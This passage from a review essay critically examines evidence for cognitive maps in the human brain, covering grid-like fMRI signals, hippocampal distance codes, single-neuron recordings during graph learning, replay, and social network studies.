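Viganò and colleagues (2023), in *Mental search of concepts is supported by egocentric vector representations*, used imaginary molecules in two colours, with each colour as a separate context. They compared patterns for movements in one context with those for movements in the other, and found the six-fold relation in the entorhinal cortex. Since every comparison crossed contexts, the result can't come from two trials showing the same coloured molecule.

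### Distance codes in the hippocampus

A six-fold signal depends only on a line's direction, not on its length or starting point. Evidence about how far apart two concepts are therefore has to come from other analyses, and in these experiments much of it comes from the hippocampus.

Park and colleagues found that activity patterns in the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex became less similar as the straight-line distance between two faces grew. That distance fitted the patterns better than the difference in either rank alone. However, the sum of the two rank differences, which is the graph distance on a four-by-four lattice, also uses both dimensions, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the brain uses straight-line distance or graph distance.

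*Hippocampal-entorhinal cognitive maps and cortical motor system represent action plans* (Barnaveli, Viganò and colleagues, 2025) reports both kinds of code in one experiment. In virtual reality, 46 people learned the effects of moving two joysticks, each with five positions. One joystick set the chance that a ball would land close enough to catch, and the other set the chance it would stay visible in flight. The link between positions and outcomes was arbitrary and differed between participants, so the map could not come from the joysticks' positions.

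When people compared two joystick settings, hippocampal activity depended on how similar the outcomes were. Entorhinal activity patterns showed the six-fold relation to the direction from one outcome to the other. A motor area on the inner surface of the frontal lobe responded more when the two plans shared an action. Park and colleagues found a distance code in the entorhinal cortex too, so this separation between regions isn't general.

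The joystick experiment sampled only 12 directions, 30° apart, which limits the control tests. At those directions, a seven-fold pattern has the same values as a five-fold one, and an eight-fold pattern the same as a four-fold one. A person whose grid angle fell halfway between two sampled directions would show no six-fold signal, even with perfect data. The fixed directions therefore hide real signals in some people rather than create false ones.

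### A grid that turns, and a signal with three peaks

If a grid helps people apply old knowledge to a new situation, it should rotate when the locations they have learned rotate. Yu, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A parietal grid-like code rotates with cognitive maps*, using a game in which 48 people moved coloured shields around a planet to block missiles. Each colour had its own target location. Occasionally, all the targets rotated together by 90° without warning, and people could work out the rest of the new locations after seeing only one or two.

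If the grid stays fixed to the screen, its angle from before the 90° turn should still predict activity afterward. If the grid turns with the targets, it shifts by one full 60° cycle plus 30°, so peaks land where the dips were and the old angle should predict the opposite pattern of activity. Yu and colleagues found this reversal in the right posterior parietal cortex (*p* = 0.009), one of several regions they tested.

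However, players adjusted within a few trials, and the parietal signal turned too slowly to account for their improvement. In other regions, activity that represented the targets' identities and locations followed performance more closely. Yu and colleagues also ran a control test of whether the parietal angle stayed stable between turns, and a four-fold pattern did as well as the six-fold one. They counter that people with a more stable six-fold angle also showed a clearer reversal (*r* = −0.43, since the reversal is negative), whereas the four-fold pattern had no such relationship.

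In *Spatially periodic computation in the entorhinal-hippocampal circuit during navigation* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026), 33 participants stretched and shrank two features of an invented object until it matched a prototype at the centre of the space. The entorhinal cortex showed a six-fold signal. The hippocampus showed a new pattern, with three peaks, 120° apart, in step with the entorhinal ones. Task performance also varied with three peaks.

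Zhang and colleagues argue that the hippocampus inherits this three-fold rhythm from grid cells, because a triangular grid looks the same after a half turn and so can't distinguish opposite directions. But a signal that is the same in opposite directions must have an even number of peaks. A three-fold signal peaks in one direction and dips in the opposite one, so something other than the symmetrical grid must distinguish them.

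The apparent effect of direction may instead reflect the starting object, because every path ran from the rim to the centre and each direction therefore went with objects from one side of the space. The researchers also compared different numbers of peaks within voxels they had selected for a six-fold or three-fold effect, which favours the selected number. However, they also found three peaks with a second method and in each of three groups of participants. The editors of *eLife* called the conclusions of an earlier version incomplete and later rated the evidence convincing. An experiment with paths that cross the space from many starting points would settle more than another analysis of these data.

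### Where the signal appears, and where it doesn't

Ma and Kragel (2026), in *Emotion knowledge is structured in a grid-like coordinate system*, scanned 18 people while they viewed faces changing expression and pairs of phrases describing emotional situations. Each trial was a movement in a space whose dimensions were valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal. In the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, activity patterns correlated at 0.080 for aligned movements and 0.073 for misaligned ones. The difference is tiny but consistent across people (*p* = 0.001), and it appeared only when the analysis assumed six-fold symmetry.

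An angle estimated from phrases predicted the signal for faces, and vice versa. When Ma and Kragel rebuilt the space from ratings of emotion categories, only the prediction from phrases to faces succeeded. They found no effect in the entorhinal cortex and suggest that the weaker signal there may be the reason.

As the home of grid cells, the entorhinal cortex ought to be the most reliable place to see their effects. Across these experiments it isn't:

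| Study | Space | People | Six-fold effect in the entorhinal cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bao and colleagues | Smells | 25 | None in average activity (*p* = 0.42), present in patterns (*p* = 0.021) |
| Park and colleagues | Social ranks | 21 | Present |
| Barnaveli and colleagues | Outcomes of actions | 46 | Present in patterns (*p* = 0.011) |
| Yu and colleagues | Rotating targets | 48 | None |
| Zhang and colleagues | Invented objects | 33 | Present on the right (*p* = 0.006) |
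| Ma and Kragel | Emotions | 18 | None (*p* = 0.56) |

Signal loss is a reasonable explanation for any single negative result in this region. But if researchers accept the positive results and attribute every negative one to signal loss, nothing can count as evidence against the positive results. Separate measurements of signal quality, like those Ma and Kragel report, make this explanation easier to check.

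The most direct challenge comes from a spatial task, where the evidence should be strongest. Kransberg, Markus and colleagues (2025) scanned 64 adults as they moved passively through a virtual room and remembered where objects were. Their conference abstract, *Failure to replicate detection of grid‐cell like representations in human fMRI*, reports an average six-fold effect close to zero (*t* = 0.19, *p* = 0.85).

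The sample was large enough to limit how big the effect could plausibly be. Measured in standard deviations across people, the 95% interval runs from about −0.22 to 0.27. The entorhinal effect was 0.34 in the joystick experiment, 0.62 in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, and 0.40 in *Entorhinal grid-like codes and time-locked network dynamics track others navigating through space*, where people watched someone else navigate. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to have hidden an effect of the usual size, but differences in the task or the sample might have. Participants didn't steer, and they were aged 18 to 78. The younger half averaged slightly above zero and the older half slightly below, but that difference wasn't significant either.

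Not every study of a concept space has found a six-fold signal. *Non-hexagonal neural dynamics in vowel space* reports that brain activity didn't follow the hexagonal pattern when people moved between vowels.

### Too many ways to find it

Researchers testing for a six-fold signal must make many choices, and several of the positive results depend on them. *Altered grid-like coding in early blind people* found no effect in 19 sighted participants when it combined the left and right entorhinal cortex (*p* = 0.30), but found one when it analysed the two sides separately. *Distance and grid-like codes support the navigation of abstract social space* took grid angles from several regions, but only those from the right frontal pole and one part of the right entorhinal cortex predicted activity elsewhere.

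Suppose a researcher can use the left side, the right side or both, can analyse average activity or patterns, and can take the angle from the entorhinal or the prefrontal cortex. If the 12 possible analyses were independent, noise would produce at least one positive result 46% of the time at the usual 5% threshold. Analyses of the same data overlap, so the real rate is lower, but still well above 5%. Comparing six peaks with other numbers of peaks doesn't fix this if the researcher has already chosen the analysis in which six did best.

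Defenders of the signal have reasonable answers. *The GridCAT* introduced a shared toolbox because no standard one existed. In the study of people watching others navigate, the results held when the researchers put back the outliers they had excluded, two from the main test and seven from a five-fold control. Ma and Kragel got similar results with several definitions of the prefrontal region and after matching aligned and misaligned trials for emotion, stimulus and response. In both the bird and the face experiments, the angle stayed stable over a week, which is hard to produce by picking among analyses of a single scan. Park and colleagues note that electrodes in surgical patients have picked up a six-fold rhythm during virtual navigation, so the pattern isn't purely a product of fMRI.

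Nobody seems to have run the decisive experiment for concept spaces, which would repeat the bird task with a large sample and fix the brain region, hemisphere and analysis in advance.

### Eye movements

Eye movements could produce a real six-fold signal unrelated to concepts. In *Entorhinal grid-like codes for visual space during memory formation*, Graichen, Linder and colleagues (2025) tracked people's gaze as they studied photographs. They used the direction of each saccade, a rapid jump of the eyes, in place of the direction of travel. Entorhinal activity followed a six-fold pattern in 29 people at one site and 20 at another, and they found no four-, five-, seven- or eight-fold effect.

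If people in a concept experiment move their eyes in a direction that matches the change they are imagining, the researcher could mistake a map of the visual field for a map of concepts. For instance, someone might picture the 16 faces on a board and look from one square to another. *Hexadirectional coding of visual space* (2018) balanced the directions of eye movements, which protects against uneven sampling, but that experiment was about visual space and found the hexadirectional signal there.

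The confound isn't equally plausible in every study. Bao and colleagues broke the link between smells and screen directions and still found their prefrontal effect. A bird's neck and legs both lie roughly along one vertical line, so watching them grow wouldn't obviously move the eyes in every direction. For faces and joystick settings, tracking gaze in the scanner and testing whether its direction explains the signal would be better than arguing from the layout of the stimuli.

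It is also unclear what the signal is for. Bao and colleagues found that people with a stronger entorhinal signal predicted smells better. Park and colleagues found no relation to speed or accuracy, although almost everyone did so well that scores varied little. In one of the photograph experiments, people with a stronger signal remembered the pictures worse (*r* = −0.51). If people use the map to make decisions, the strength of the signal should be more consistently related to how well they decide.

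### What six peaks say about eigenvectors

On an open, continuous surface, the eigenvectors of the Laplacian are waves, and a wave's eigenvalue depends only on its wavelength. Adding three equal waves whose directions differ by 60° gives a triangular grid, which is also an eigenvector because the three waves share an eigenvalue. A square pattern built from two such waves at right angles is an eigenvector too, as is a single set of stripes. A six-fold signal is therefore consistent with the idea that grid cells follow eigenvectors, but it doesn't follow from that idea without an extra constraint, such as the ban on negative connections in Dordek and colleagues' model.

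The six-fold signal also doesn't show that slow patterns dominate. The slowest patterns in a square space change only once from one side to the other, and a triangular grid with several firing fields has to vary faster than that. If six-fold signals come from eigenvectors, they come from faster-varying ones, which a strongly spectral map would mostly suppress.

The three waves that add up to a triangular grid share an eigenvalue in continuous space, but not on a square lattice. On an endless square lattice, a wave that repeats every four nodes has an eigenvalue of 2 along a row and 2.17 at 60° to the row. The sum of the three waves is therefore not an eigenvector, though the square pattern still is. If people stored the 16 faces as a four-by-four lattice and their neurons followed its eigenvectors, four peaks would be a more natural prediction than six.

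The community graph has no directions to analyse. A researcher could draw it on a page and measure angles between the nodes, but those angles would depend on how it was drawn. Even in a continuous space, directions depend on how much weight each feature gets. If the brain gives one feature 1.5 times the weight of the other, grid axes at 0°, 60° and 120° in the brain's map will appear at 0°, 49° and 131° in the experimenter's. Bao and colleagues reduced this risk by matching the perceived strengths of their two smells.

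Kim and Maguire (2019), in *Can we study 3D grid codes non-invasively in the human brain?*, found that in three dimensions the direction test can detect only one of the grid arrangements that theorists have proposed. Many graphs, like many real concepts, don't fit on a flat surface, so we would learn little about them from a missing six-fold signal.

The distance codes bear more directly on whether a learned map is spectral. If we link faces that are one rank apart on a dimension, as the training comparisons did, the slowest pattern on that graph puts the four ranks in order, with the middle gap 1.41 times as wide as the outer two. This is a mild S-shaped distortion of even spacing, and Park and colleagues report that their data couldn't clearly distinguish evenly spaced ranks from certain S-shaped spacings. Their hippocampal map may therefore be spectral, or it may be flat with evenly spaced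 ranks. With ten ranks on each dimension, the middle gap would be 3.2 times as wide as the outermost ones, making the two maps much easier to tell apart.

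## Recordings from single neurons

Repetition suppression suggests that linked pictures activate some of the same neurons, but a scanner can't show this directly. Researchers can check it in some people with severe epilepsy, who have electrodes placed deep in their brains so that surgeons can find where seizures begin. Fine wires at the electrode tips also pick up spikes from nearby neurons.

In *Human hippocampal and entorhinal neurons encode the temporal structure of experience*, Tacikowski, Kalender and colleagues (2024) recorded 1,456 units from 17 patients over 21 sessions. A unit is a group of similarly shaped spikes, which may come from one neuron or from a few that the researchers couldn't separate. For simplicity, they call each unit a neuron.

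Patients first looked at about 120 images. The researchers chose six of these, all pictures of people that had produced strong responses in particular neurons, and assigned them to a graph shaped like a triangle. Three outer pictures sat at the corners and three inner pictures at the midpoints of the sides. Each outer picture had links to the two nearest inner pictures, and the three inner pictures had links to one another.

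The experiment had eight phases of about 120 pictures each. In the first, the order of the pictures was unrelated to the graph, and patients judged whether each picture showed a man or a woman. During the next six, the order was a random walk on the graph, and patients judged whether each picture was mirror-reversed. The last phase repeated the first. No patient reported noticing the graph, but in the last phase they responded more slowly when a picture followed one that it had never followed during the random walk.

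### Neurons that come to respond to linked pictures

The researchers first looked for selective neurons, meaning neurons that already responded more to one of the six pictures than to the rest before the walk began. A selective neuron counted as relational if, late in the walk, it responded more to pictures linked to its preferred one than to unlinked pictures, and if its response to the linked pictures had grown since the start of the walk.

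The entorhinal cortex had 42 relational neurons (20% of those recorded there) and the hippocampus had 55 (16%). Both counts were higher than in shuffled data (*p* = 0.024 and 0.012). These neurons were bound to show a graph effect late in the walk, because the researchers had selected them for it. The last phase is a better test because the researchers didn't use it to select neurons. In that phase, the neurons still responded more strongly to linked pictures than they had before the walk (*p* = 0.018).

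Relational neurons also responded less and less to the pictures that had originally produced their strongest responses. Some decline is expected, because a picture that produces the strongest response in one phase will tend to produce a weaker one in the next.

Other recordings make this change in tuning somewhat surprising. In *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025) found that neurons in this part of the brain don't adjust their responses to context. Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026) recorded 3,109 neurons and found that those carrying information about an item were largely separate from those carrying information about its context. The results may be compatible, because most neurons in the graph experiment weren't relational, and the researchers tested the neurons' selectivity on only six pictures.

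### Reading the graph from many neurons

Tacikowski and colleagues also trained a decoder, a program that uses the spikes of many neurons to estimate which picture a patient is seeing. They trained it only on data from before the walk and applied it to the later phases. The decoder used all 546 hippocampal and entorhinal neurons, whether selective or not.

As the walk went on, the decoder assigned less probability to the picture on the screen and more to the pictures linked to it. The probability for unlinked pictures didn't change significantly. Electrode drift could make the decoder worse at recognising the current picture, but wouldn't by itself shift the lost probability to the linked pictures.

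The difference between linked and unlinked pictures persisted when the order was random again (*p* < 0.001). Linked pictures no longer tended to follow each other, so lingering activity from the previous picture can't easily explain the result. The researchers found no consistent effect in 910 neurons from other regions.

Any two unlinked pictures on this graph are two links apart, so the decoder result could reflect only a record of which pictures had followed each other. The researchers therefore tested five more patients on a diamond-shaped graph. Late in the walk, relational neurons in the hippocampus responded more to pictures two links from their preferred picture than to pictures three links away. The decoder showed the same pattern. This is better evidence that neural activity reflects graded distance, although it comes from only 221 neurons.

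### Three templates for the same map

To find out which distance best matched the neurons' responses, Tacikowski and colleagues measured how much the average responses differed between each pair of pictures. They compared these differences with three templates: the number of links (geodesic), the straight-line distance in a drawing of the triangle (Euclidean), and a "successor" template. The last was in fact communicability with its sign reversed, the measure Garvert and colleagues had used with fMRI.

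The table gives the values for each kind of pair, along with the distances in a layout built from the two slowest patterns of the ordinary Laplacian. Higher communicability means that two pictures are closer.

| Pair of pictures | Pairs | Geodesic | Euclidean | Communicability | Slowest patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two inner | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5.9 | 0.61 |
| Linked inner and outer | 6 | 1 | 1 | 4.0 | 1.03 |
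| Unlinked inner and outer | 3 | 2 | 1.73 | 3.3 | 1.50 |
| Two outer | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1.9 | 2 |

Communicability places the inner pictures close together because many short routes connect them. All three templates fitted better during the walk than before it, and the successor template fitted best. In the last phase, only the successor template still fitted better than it had before the walk (*p* = 0.043). In that phase it also fitted better than the geodesic template (*p* = 0.03), but not reliably better than the Euclidean one (*p* = 0.083).

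The templates are very similar. Across the 15 pairs, the successor template's ranks correlate at 0.92 with the Euclidean template's and at 0.89 with the geodesic template's. The successor and Euclidean templates rank the pairs differently only because the successor template puts two inner pictures closer together than a linked inner and outer picture.

That difference could come from noise. A random walk visits each inner picture about twice as often as each outer one, so the average responses to outer pictures are noisier. If the noise in a single response has variance σ², it adds this much to the expected squared distance between two averages:

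$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n_i}+\frac{1}{n_j}\right)$$

Here $n_i$ and $n_j$ are the numbers of times the two pictures appeared. Even if the neurons had learned nothing, inner pairs would seem closest and outer pairs farthest apart. The ranks of these spurious distances would correlate at 0.92 with the successor template, 0.75 with the Euclidean one and 0.65 with the geodesic one.

Tacikowski and colleagues checked for effects of familiarity and found that neurons responded about equally strongly to inner and outer pictures. But this check doesn't address the noise in the averaged responses, and the published methods mention no correction for the unequal numbers of presentations. The last phase largely avoids the problem because it showed inner and outer pictures about equally often, and the successor template's advantage was weakest in that phase.

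Another result fits none of the three templates well. Each inner picture is linked to only two of the three outer pictures, so the third is farther away in every template. Yet neurons that preferred an inner picture didn't respond significantly differently to the outer pictures (*p* = 0.98). The researchers interpret this as a sign that the neurons' receptive fields (the sets of pictures they respond to) are symmetrical, like a place cell's in an open area. It could also mean that the neurons' responses hadn't come to reflect which outer pictures were linked to the preferred one.

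### Prediction or eigenvectors?

The successor template's better fit doesn't necessarily show that the neurons predict future pictures. Communicability counts the routes between pictures, whereas a learner would experience how often each picture is visited. Outer pictures have two possible successors and inner ones have four, so the true probability of each transition is 0.5 from an outer picture and 0.25 from an inner one.

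At β = 0.3, the memory-error model assigns a probability of 0.28 to a linked inner picture after an outer one, and 0.14 to a linked outer picture after an inner one. Their average is 0.21, close to the 0.22 for one inner picture after another. The template therefore gives the inner pictures a much larger advantage than the model does. When β is above about 0.41, the average is larger than the probability for one inner picture after another.

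The experiment didn't test eigenvectors, and its templates couldn't have isolated them. The two slowest patterns of the ordinary Laplacian rank the 15 pairs exactly as communicability does, so a rank correlation can't distinguish that spectral map from the successor template. The two slowest patterns of the random-walk Laplacian put each inner picture exactly halfway between its two corners, which gives the Euclidean template. The successor template's advantage would therefore be evidence for the first spectral map and against the second.

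The tuning of individual neurons could provide more direct evidence. A relational neuron initially responds most to one picture, then comes to respond more to that picture's neighbours in the graph, which looks more like a code for expected items than for eigenvectors. But the researchers chose pictures that had strongly activated particular neurons, and then looked for relational neurons only among the selective ones. They might have missed a neuron that followed a pattern across the whole graph at both steps.

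It is also unclear how well the pooled map describes individual patients. Each session contributed about 26 hippocampal and entorhinal neurons on average and used its own pictures, which the researchers matched across sessions by their positions on the graph. Patients whose neurons fitted the successor template better slowed down more at steps that had never occurred in the walk, which suggests that the fit is informative about individuals. However, all the patients had epilepsy, and doctors placed the electrodes according to clinical need.

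Hippocampal neurons represented the graph more accurately during the walk, but the successor pattern lasted better in the entorhinal cortex after the walk ended (*p* = 0.037). Removing neurons from the analysis also weakened the pattern faster in the hippocampus. Tacikowski and colleagues suggest that the entorhinal cortex stores positions in a more stable form, separate from the objects at those positions. This would fit theories in which the entorhinal cortex holds a compressed map, but the researchers didn't test whether the compression uses eigenvectors.

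### Do neurons replay paths through the graph?

The pictures appeared seconds apart, but connections between neurons change most readily when the neurons fire within a few tens of milliseconds of each other. Replay could bring the firing close enough together in time. When a rat rests, place cells that fired one after another along a path often fire again in the same order, but much faster.

Tacikowski and colleagues looked for replay in the breaks between phases. They took groups of three selective neurons that responded most to pictures along a path on the graph: the first neuron to a starting picture, the second to a picture linked to it, and the third to a picture two links from the start. They looked for moments when the second and third neurons both fired within 30 ms of the first. Groups in which the second neuron reliably fired before the third became more common as patients learned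 (*p* < 0.001), while groups with the opposite order did not.

This differs from a rat's replay because the walk crossed every link in both directions, so patients never learned one correct order. The neuron for the nearer picture tends to fire first, which could happen if activity simply spreads through strengthened connections.

Asabuki and Clopath (2025), in *Embedding stochastic dynamics of the environment in spontaneous activity by prediction-based plasticity*, simulated a network that works somewhat like this. They trained it on a sequence, then gave it only a constant background input. Its groups of neurons kept activating one another, with roughly the same transition probabilities as the sequence. When they trained the network on a community graph, linked groups followed each other much more often than unlinked ones.

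In *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026) tested replay with a fixed order. They recorded 1,415 units from 17 patients who had learned an illustrated story in the evening, and continued recording overnight. Eighty-six were concept cells, which respond to both the picture and the written name of a person or object. In the hippocampus, pairs of concept cells for items in the story fired together more than other pairs did, especially during ripples, which are brief bursts of fast activity in deep sleep.

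But the order of firing didn't follow the story. Among hippocampal pairs of selective neurons with a clear firing order, 11 of 28 matched the story's order during deep sleep, and 11 of 32 matched it while patients were awake. These samples are small, but neither shows a bias towards the learned order. The two experiments are compatible if neurons for related items become linked without storing which item came first. In that case, the graph experiment would be evidence for learned associations rather than for replay of particular paths through the graph.

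Other parts of the brain may still preserve order. In *Sleep strengthens successor representations of learned sequences in humans*, scalp recordings taken as people viewed a picture carried information about the category of the next picture in a learned sequence, even though order didn't matter for the task. *Replay in the human visual cortex during brief task pauses* links replay in fMRI signals to implicit learning of successor representations, but the researchers couldn't decode the pictures from the hippocampus.

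### Field potentials and newer recordings

Larger electrode contacts record field potentials, which combine the electrical activity of many cells. Stiso, Lynn and colleagues (2022), in *Neurophysiological Evidence for Cognitive Map Formation during Sequence Learning*, recorded these potentials from 11 patients during a key-press task. Some patients saw a walk on a graph with two communities of five nodes, and the others saw one on a 10-node ring lattice.

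The researchers estimated each patient's β from reaction times and calculated the map that the memory-error model predicts. They then looked for contacts where the differences between responses to the ten keys matched this map. They measured these differences with a cross-validated distance, which avoids the noise bias described above by comparing separate sets of trials.

Across all regions, 46 contacts (5.0%) matched the predicted map. The researchers calculated that chance would produce slightly under 5%, so the overall count is little evidence of a map. The amygdala stood out, with matches at 3 of 11 contacts. Chance would produce 3 or more matches among 11 contacts about 1.5% of the time, but the analysis covered more than 40 regions. Only 3.9% of hippocampal contacts matched.

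When Stiso and colleagues reduced the activity in the matching contacts to two dimensions, it also separated the two communities well. But they had chosen these contacts because their activity resembled the predicted map, which already contains the communities. The patients' behaviour doesn't add much support, since they didn't reliably slow down at crossings (*p* = 0.36), though a larger online group did.

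*Neural processing of high-order auditory structures in humans* (Pesnot Lerousseau, 2026) combines both kinds of recording while patients listen to sounds on a community graph. Preliminary results show a response to a sound's position in the graph after about 150 ms, in the hippocampus, the rest of the temporal lobe and prefrontal areas. The timing matches the earlier MEG result. The response is compatible with surprise at a crossing between communities, and the planned analysis of distances between sounds would be more informative about the map itself.

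A ring would avoid the unequal numbers of links and visits that complicate the triangle. In *Representation of visual sequences in the tuning and topology of neuronal activity*, patients viewed looping sequences of pictures while researchers recorded from the hippocampus. A related abstract from the Cognitive Neuroscience Society concludes that hippocampal neurons encode a sequence's structure in the distances between their responses. A circular map would be good evidence that neurons had learned the loop. But to separate graph distance from the slowest patterns, researchers would have to measure how quickly the differences between responses grow around the loop, as with the key-press ring.

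## Field studies of real social networks

In the experiments on abstract graphs, researchers designed the graph and usually assigned pictures to its nodes at random. In a friendship network, people choose their own positions, and researchers have to measure the links with a survey. They don't know what each person has seen of the others over months of living or studying together. Two friends may also share a dormitory, a hobby or a temperament, so a brain region that represents them similarly may be reflecting one of those instead of their friendship.

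### Positions seen from one viewer

*Spontaneous neural encoding of social network position* (Parkinson, Kleinbaum and Wheatley, 2017) surveyed 275 of the 277 first-year students in an American business programme. Each student went through a list of classmates and ticked the ones they spent free time with most often. About three months later, 21 of the students lay in a scanner and watched silent two-second videos of 12 classmates. They only had to press a button when the same video appeared twice in a row, so the task gave them no reason to think about friendships.

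The researchers gave each classmate three scores:

- **Social distance** is the number of links from the viewer, so a friend is at distance 1 and a friend of a friend at distance 2.
- **Eigenvector centrality** is high for people whom other central people name as friends.
- **Constraint** is high when a person's friends also know each other. A person with low constraint is a broker, who connects people with no other link between them.

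Each viewer saw four classmates at each of distances 1, 2 and 3. Two of the four were the most central classmates at that distance and two were the least central, so centrality and distance varied separately.

The formula for constraint is

$$C_i = \sum_j \Big(P_{ij} + \sum_q P_{iq}P_{qj}\Big)^2$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is the share of person *i*'s ties that go to *j*, and *q* runs over their mutual friends. Someone with three friends who don't know each other has a constraint of 0.33. If the four form a closed group in which everyone knows everyone else, the constraint rises to 0.93.

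Parkinson and colleagues used representational similarity analysis to test whether classmates with similar scores evoked similar patterns of activity. Social distance predicted the patterns in the lateral temporal cortex and the lower parietal lobe, but not in the hippocampus. Centrality predicted them in the medial prefrontal cortex, the precuneus and several other regions, including visual areas. Constraint did so mainly in the superior temporal cortex. Together, the three scores explained up to 40% of the variation in similarity, but luck probably inflated that figure because it comes from the best location in a search of the whole brain.

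The distance result gives little information about how far apart the classmates are from each other. For each pair of classmates, the researchers used the difference between their distances from the viewer, so two of the viewer's friends count as identical even if they have never met. Of the 66 pairs, 18 have a difference of zero. A brain region could produce this result by sorting people into friends, acquaintances and near-strangers, without any map of the links among them.

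### Centrality is an eigenvector, but not a slow one

Eigenvector centrality sounds closer to a spectral map. If $A_{ij}$ is 1 when person *j* names person *i* as a friend and 0 otherwise, the centralities satisfy

$$x_i = \frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_j A_{ij}\,x_j$$

where λ is the largest eigenvalue of *A*. The scores are therefore the leading eigenvector of the friendship matrix. On a graph where every node has the same number of links, however, this is just the constant pattern, so everyone on the 15-node community graph has the same centrality, whichever community they belong to.

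On irregular graphs, eigenvector centrality can reflect group membership. Suppose six people who all know each other have a single link to another group of five who all know each other. A typical member of the larger group has five friends and a typical member of the smaller group has four, but the member of the larger group has about six times the centrality. This is because the leading eigenvector concentrates on the densest part of the network.

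Centrality is a single number for each person, so it doesn't show who is close to whom. A viewer could estimate it without a map of the network, by noticing who gets invited most often. Parkinson and colleagues suggest that the effect in visual areas may arise because people pay more attention to well-connected classmates, which would not require a map either.

An earlier experiment by Zerubavel and colleagues (2015) measured popularity more simply, by how much the other members of a group liked each person. In the experiment, described in *Amygdala Represents Diverse Forms of Intangible Knowledge*, members of two groups of 13 viewed one another's faces in a scanner. The popularity of the person shown predicted activity in the viewer's amygdala, ventromedial prefrontal cortex and ventral striatum, even after controls for attractiveness, sex and closeness to the viewer. Morelli and colleagues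 (2018) found related effects when students saw dormitory members whom their peers often named as sources of friendship and support. Both results concern a person's value to the group, which people can learn without knowing who likes whom.

Researchers have also tested whether friends' brains respond alike. Parkinson and colleagues reported in 2018 that friends responded more similarly to video clips than people farther apart in their network did. Baek, Hyon and colleagues scanned 63 students for *In-degree centrality in a social network is linked to coordinated neural activity* (2022) and found that students whom more people named as friends responded more like their peers. Both studies measured how people process films. Viewers could respond alike because they share interests, even if none of them knew the network's structure.

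### Familiarity, shared traits and shared places

Familiarity is the most obvious alternative explanation for the distance effect. After the scan, Parkinson's participants said they felt closer to classmates at shorter network distances, spent more of their social time with them and talked to them more often. A brain region that represented only how well the viewer knew each person would produce much the same table of similarities. A stricter test would leave out the viewer's own friends and compare classmates at distances 2 and 3, matched for time spent with the viewer.

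Faces are another problem, because the traits strangers infer from a person's face are related to that person's centrality (Schwyck, Du and colleagues, 2022, *Neural encoding of novel social networks*). A brain response that seems to reflect centrality could therefore be a response to the face itself. Schwyck and colleagues used newly learned networks to separate position from familiarity and appearance, and concluded that people give priority to others' centrality. This makes the field results on centrality more believable, but not those on distance.

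Peer and colleagues (2021) came closer to measuring a map, because they compared people in a network with each other and not only with the participant. According to Scimex's *Your brain stores enough information to recognise hundreds of people*, participants thought about people from their own Facebook networks. The more mutual friends two people had, the more similar the patterns they evoked in the retrosplenial complex, a region that also processes spatial information.

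The number of mutual friends is the number of two-step routes between two people, or $(A^2)_{ij}$. It doesn't distinguish a pair three links apart from a pair ten links apart, since neither pair has any mutual friends. People with many mutual friends tend to come from the same school, workplace or town, so a region that represents places might group them by where the participant knows them from. The retrosplenial patterns also reflected each person's affiliation with the participant, according to Neuroscience News, so familiarity could have contributed here too.

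### Inferring friendships nobody has seen

Researchers can also study the map through the systematic errors people make about who is friends with whom. In *Cognitive representations of social networks in isolated villages*, Feltham, Forastiere and Christakis (2025) tested 10,072 adults in 82 Honduran villages. The villagers overestimated how much relatives interact, and were 33 percentage points more accurate about ties between people who weren't related. They could make this error just by knowing who is related to whom, without representing a graph. But people also assume that friends of friends are friends, which might come from a graded map.

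In *Abstract cognitive maps of social network structure aid adaptive inference*, Son, Bhandari and FeldmanHall (2023) invented a network of 13 people to study this without the confounds of real life. Sixty participants saw the network's members in the order of a random walk through it, and another 28 saw pairs of friends in random order. Both groups then said whether each possible pair were friends.

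Son and colleagues explained the answers with a successor representation that extended an average of 5.9 steps ahead after the random walk and 2.3 steps after the pairs. People varied widely, and a third of the random-walk group and 43% of the pairs group mostly just memorised the friendships.

Changing the graph can't settle whether the blurring comes from mistakes about order, but the result from the pairs offers some evidence. When pairs appear in random order, linking someone by mistake to a person seen earlier connects people more or less at random, so it wouldn't favour friends of friends. A successor learner can still connect friends of friends, because seeing Ann with Ben also links Ann to the people it already predicts will follow Ben. People can therefore infer multi-step relations without the memory errors that Lynn and colleagues propose, although such errors might help to explain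 why the random walk produced a longer horizon.

However, participants knew that the links meant friendship, so they may have stored the pairs accurately and inferred at the test that two people with a friend in common probably know each other. Participants who see a sequence of fractals have no such expectation about the links.

The learned map also predicted participants' guesses about trust. Participants who had seen the pairs guessed how much of $10 each network member would entrust to every other member. Those with longer horizons in the friendship task guessed that people would entrust more money to distant members of the network.

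Replay during rest may help people join separate pairs into a larger map. In *Replay shapes abstract cognitive maps for efficient social navigation*, Son, Vives and colleagues (2024) studied this in an artificial network, using models of learning to work out the role of replay (Brown University, 2024). In Scientific American's *How influential people map their social world*, FeldmanHall writes that people's maps became fuzzier after a rest that included sleep, which brought out the overall shape of the network. This is less direct evidence for replay than recordings of neurons firing in sequence.

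Son and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment by Sehl and colleagues in which 180 people learned only how many friends two strangers had and how many they shared. People were more likely to infer a friendship when the strangers shared a larger proportion of their friends, and when each had 12 friends instead of 6. Son and colleagues argue that a rule about mutual friends can't explain the second effect, because the proportion stayed the same. But if the proportion stays the same, doubling the number of friends also doubles the number of mutual friends, so someone who only counted mutual friends would show both effects.

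David Krackhardt's 1987 data cover 21 managers at a technology company, who reported both whom they went to for advice and whom they thought everyone else went to. A successor representation with γ = 0.7 predicted these beliefs better than a rule that closes triangles or a division into communities. It also predicted which of two equally consulted managers their colleagues would think more central, matching the beliefs of 18 of the 21 managers for one pair and 15 of 21 for another. The managers worked together and probably shared impressions, so their answers aren't 21 independent observations.

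Status also mattered. The model wrongly predicted that colleagues would see one vice president as marginal. When Son and colleagues trained it on twice as many observations of senior leaders giving advice, the rank correlation between predicted and perceived centrality rose from 0.43 to 0.51. The model's fit therefore depended on a guess about what people had observed, whereas laboratory researchers know exactly which transitions each person has seen.

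### Does knowing the network help?

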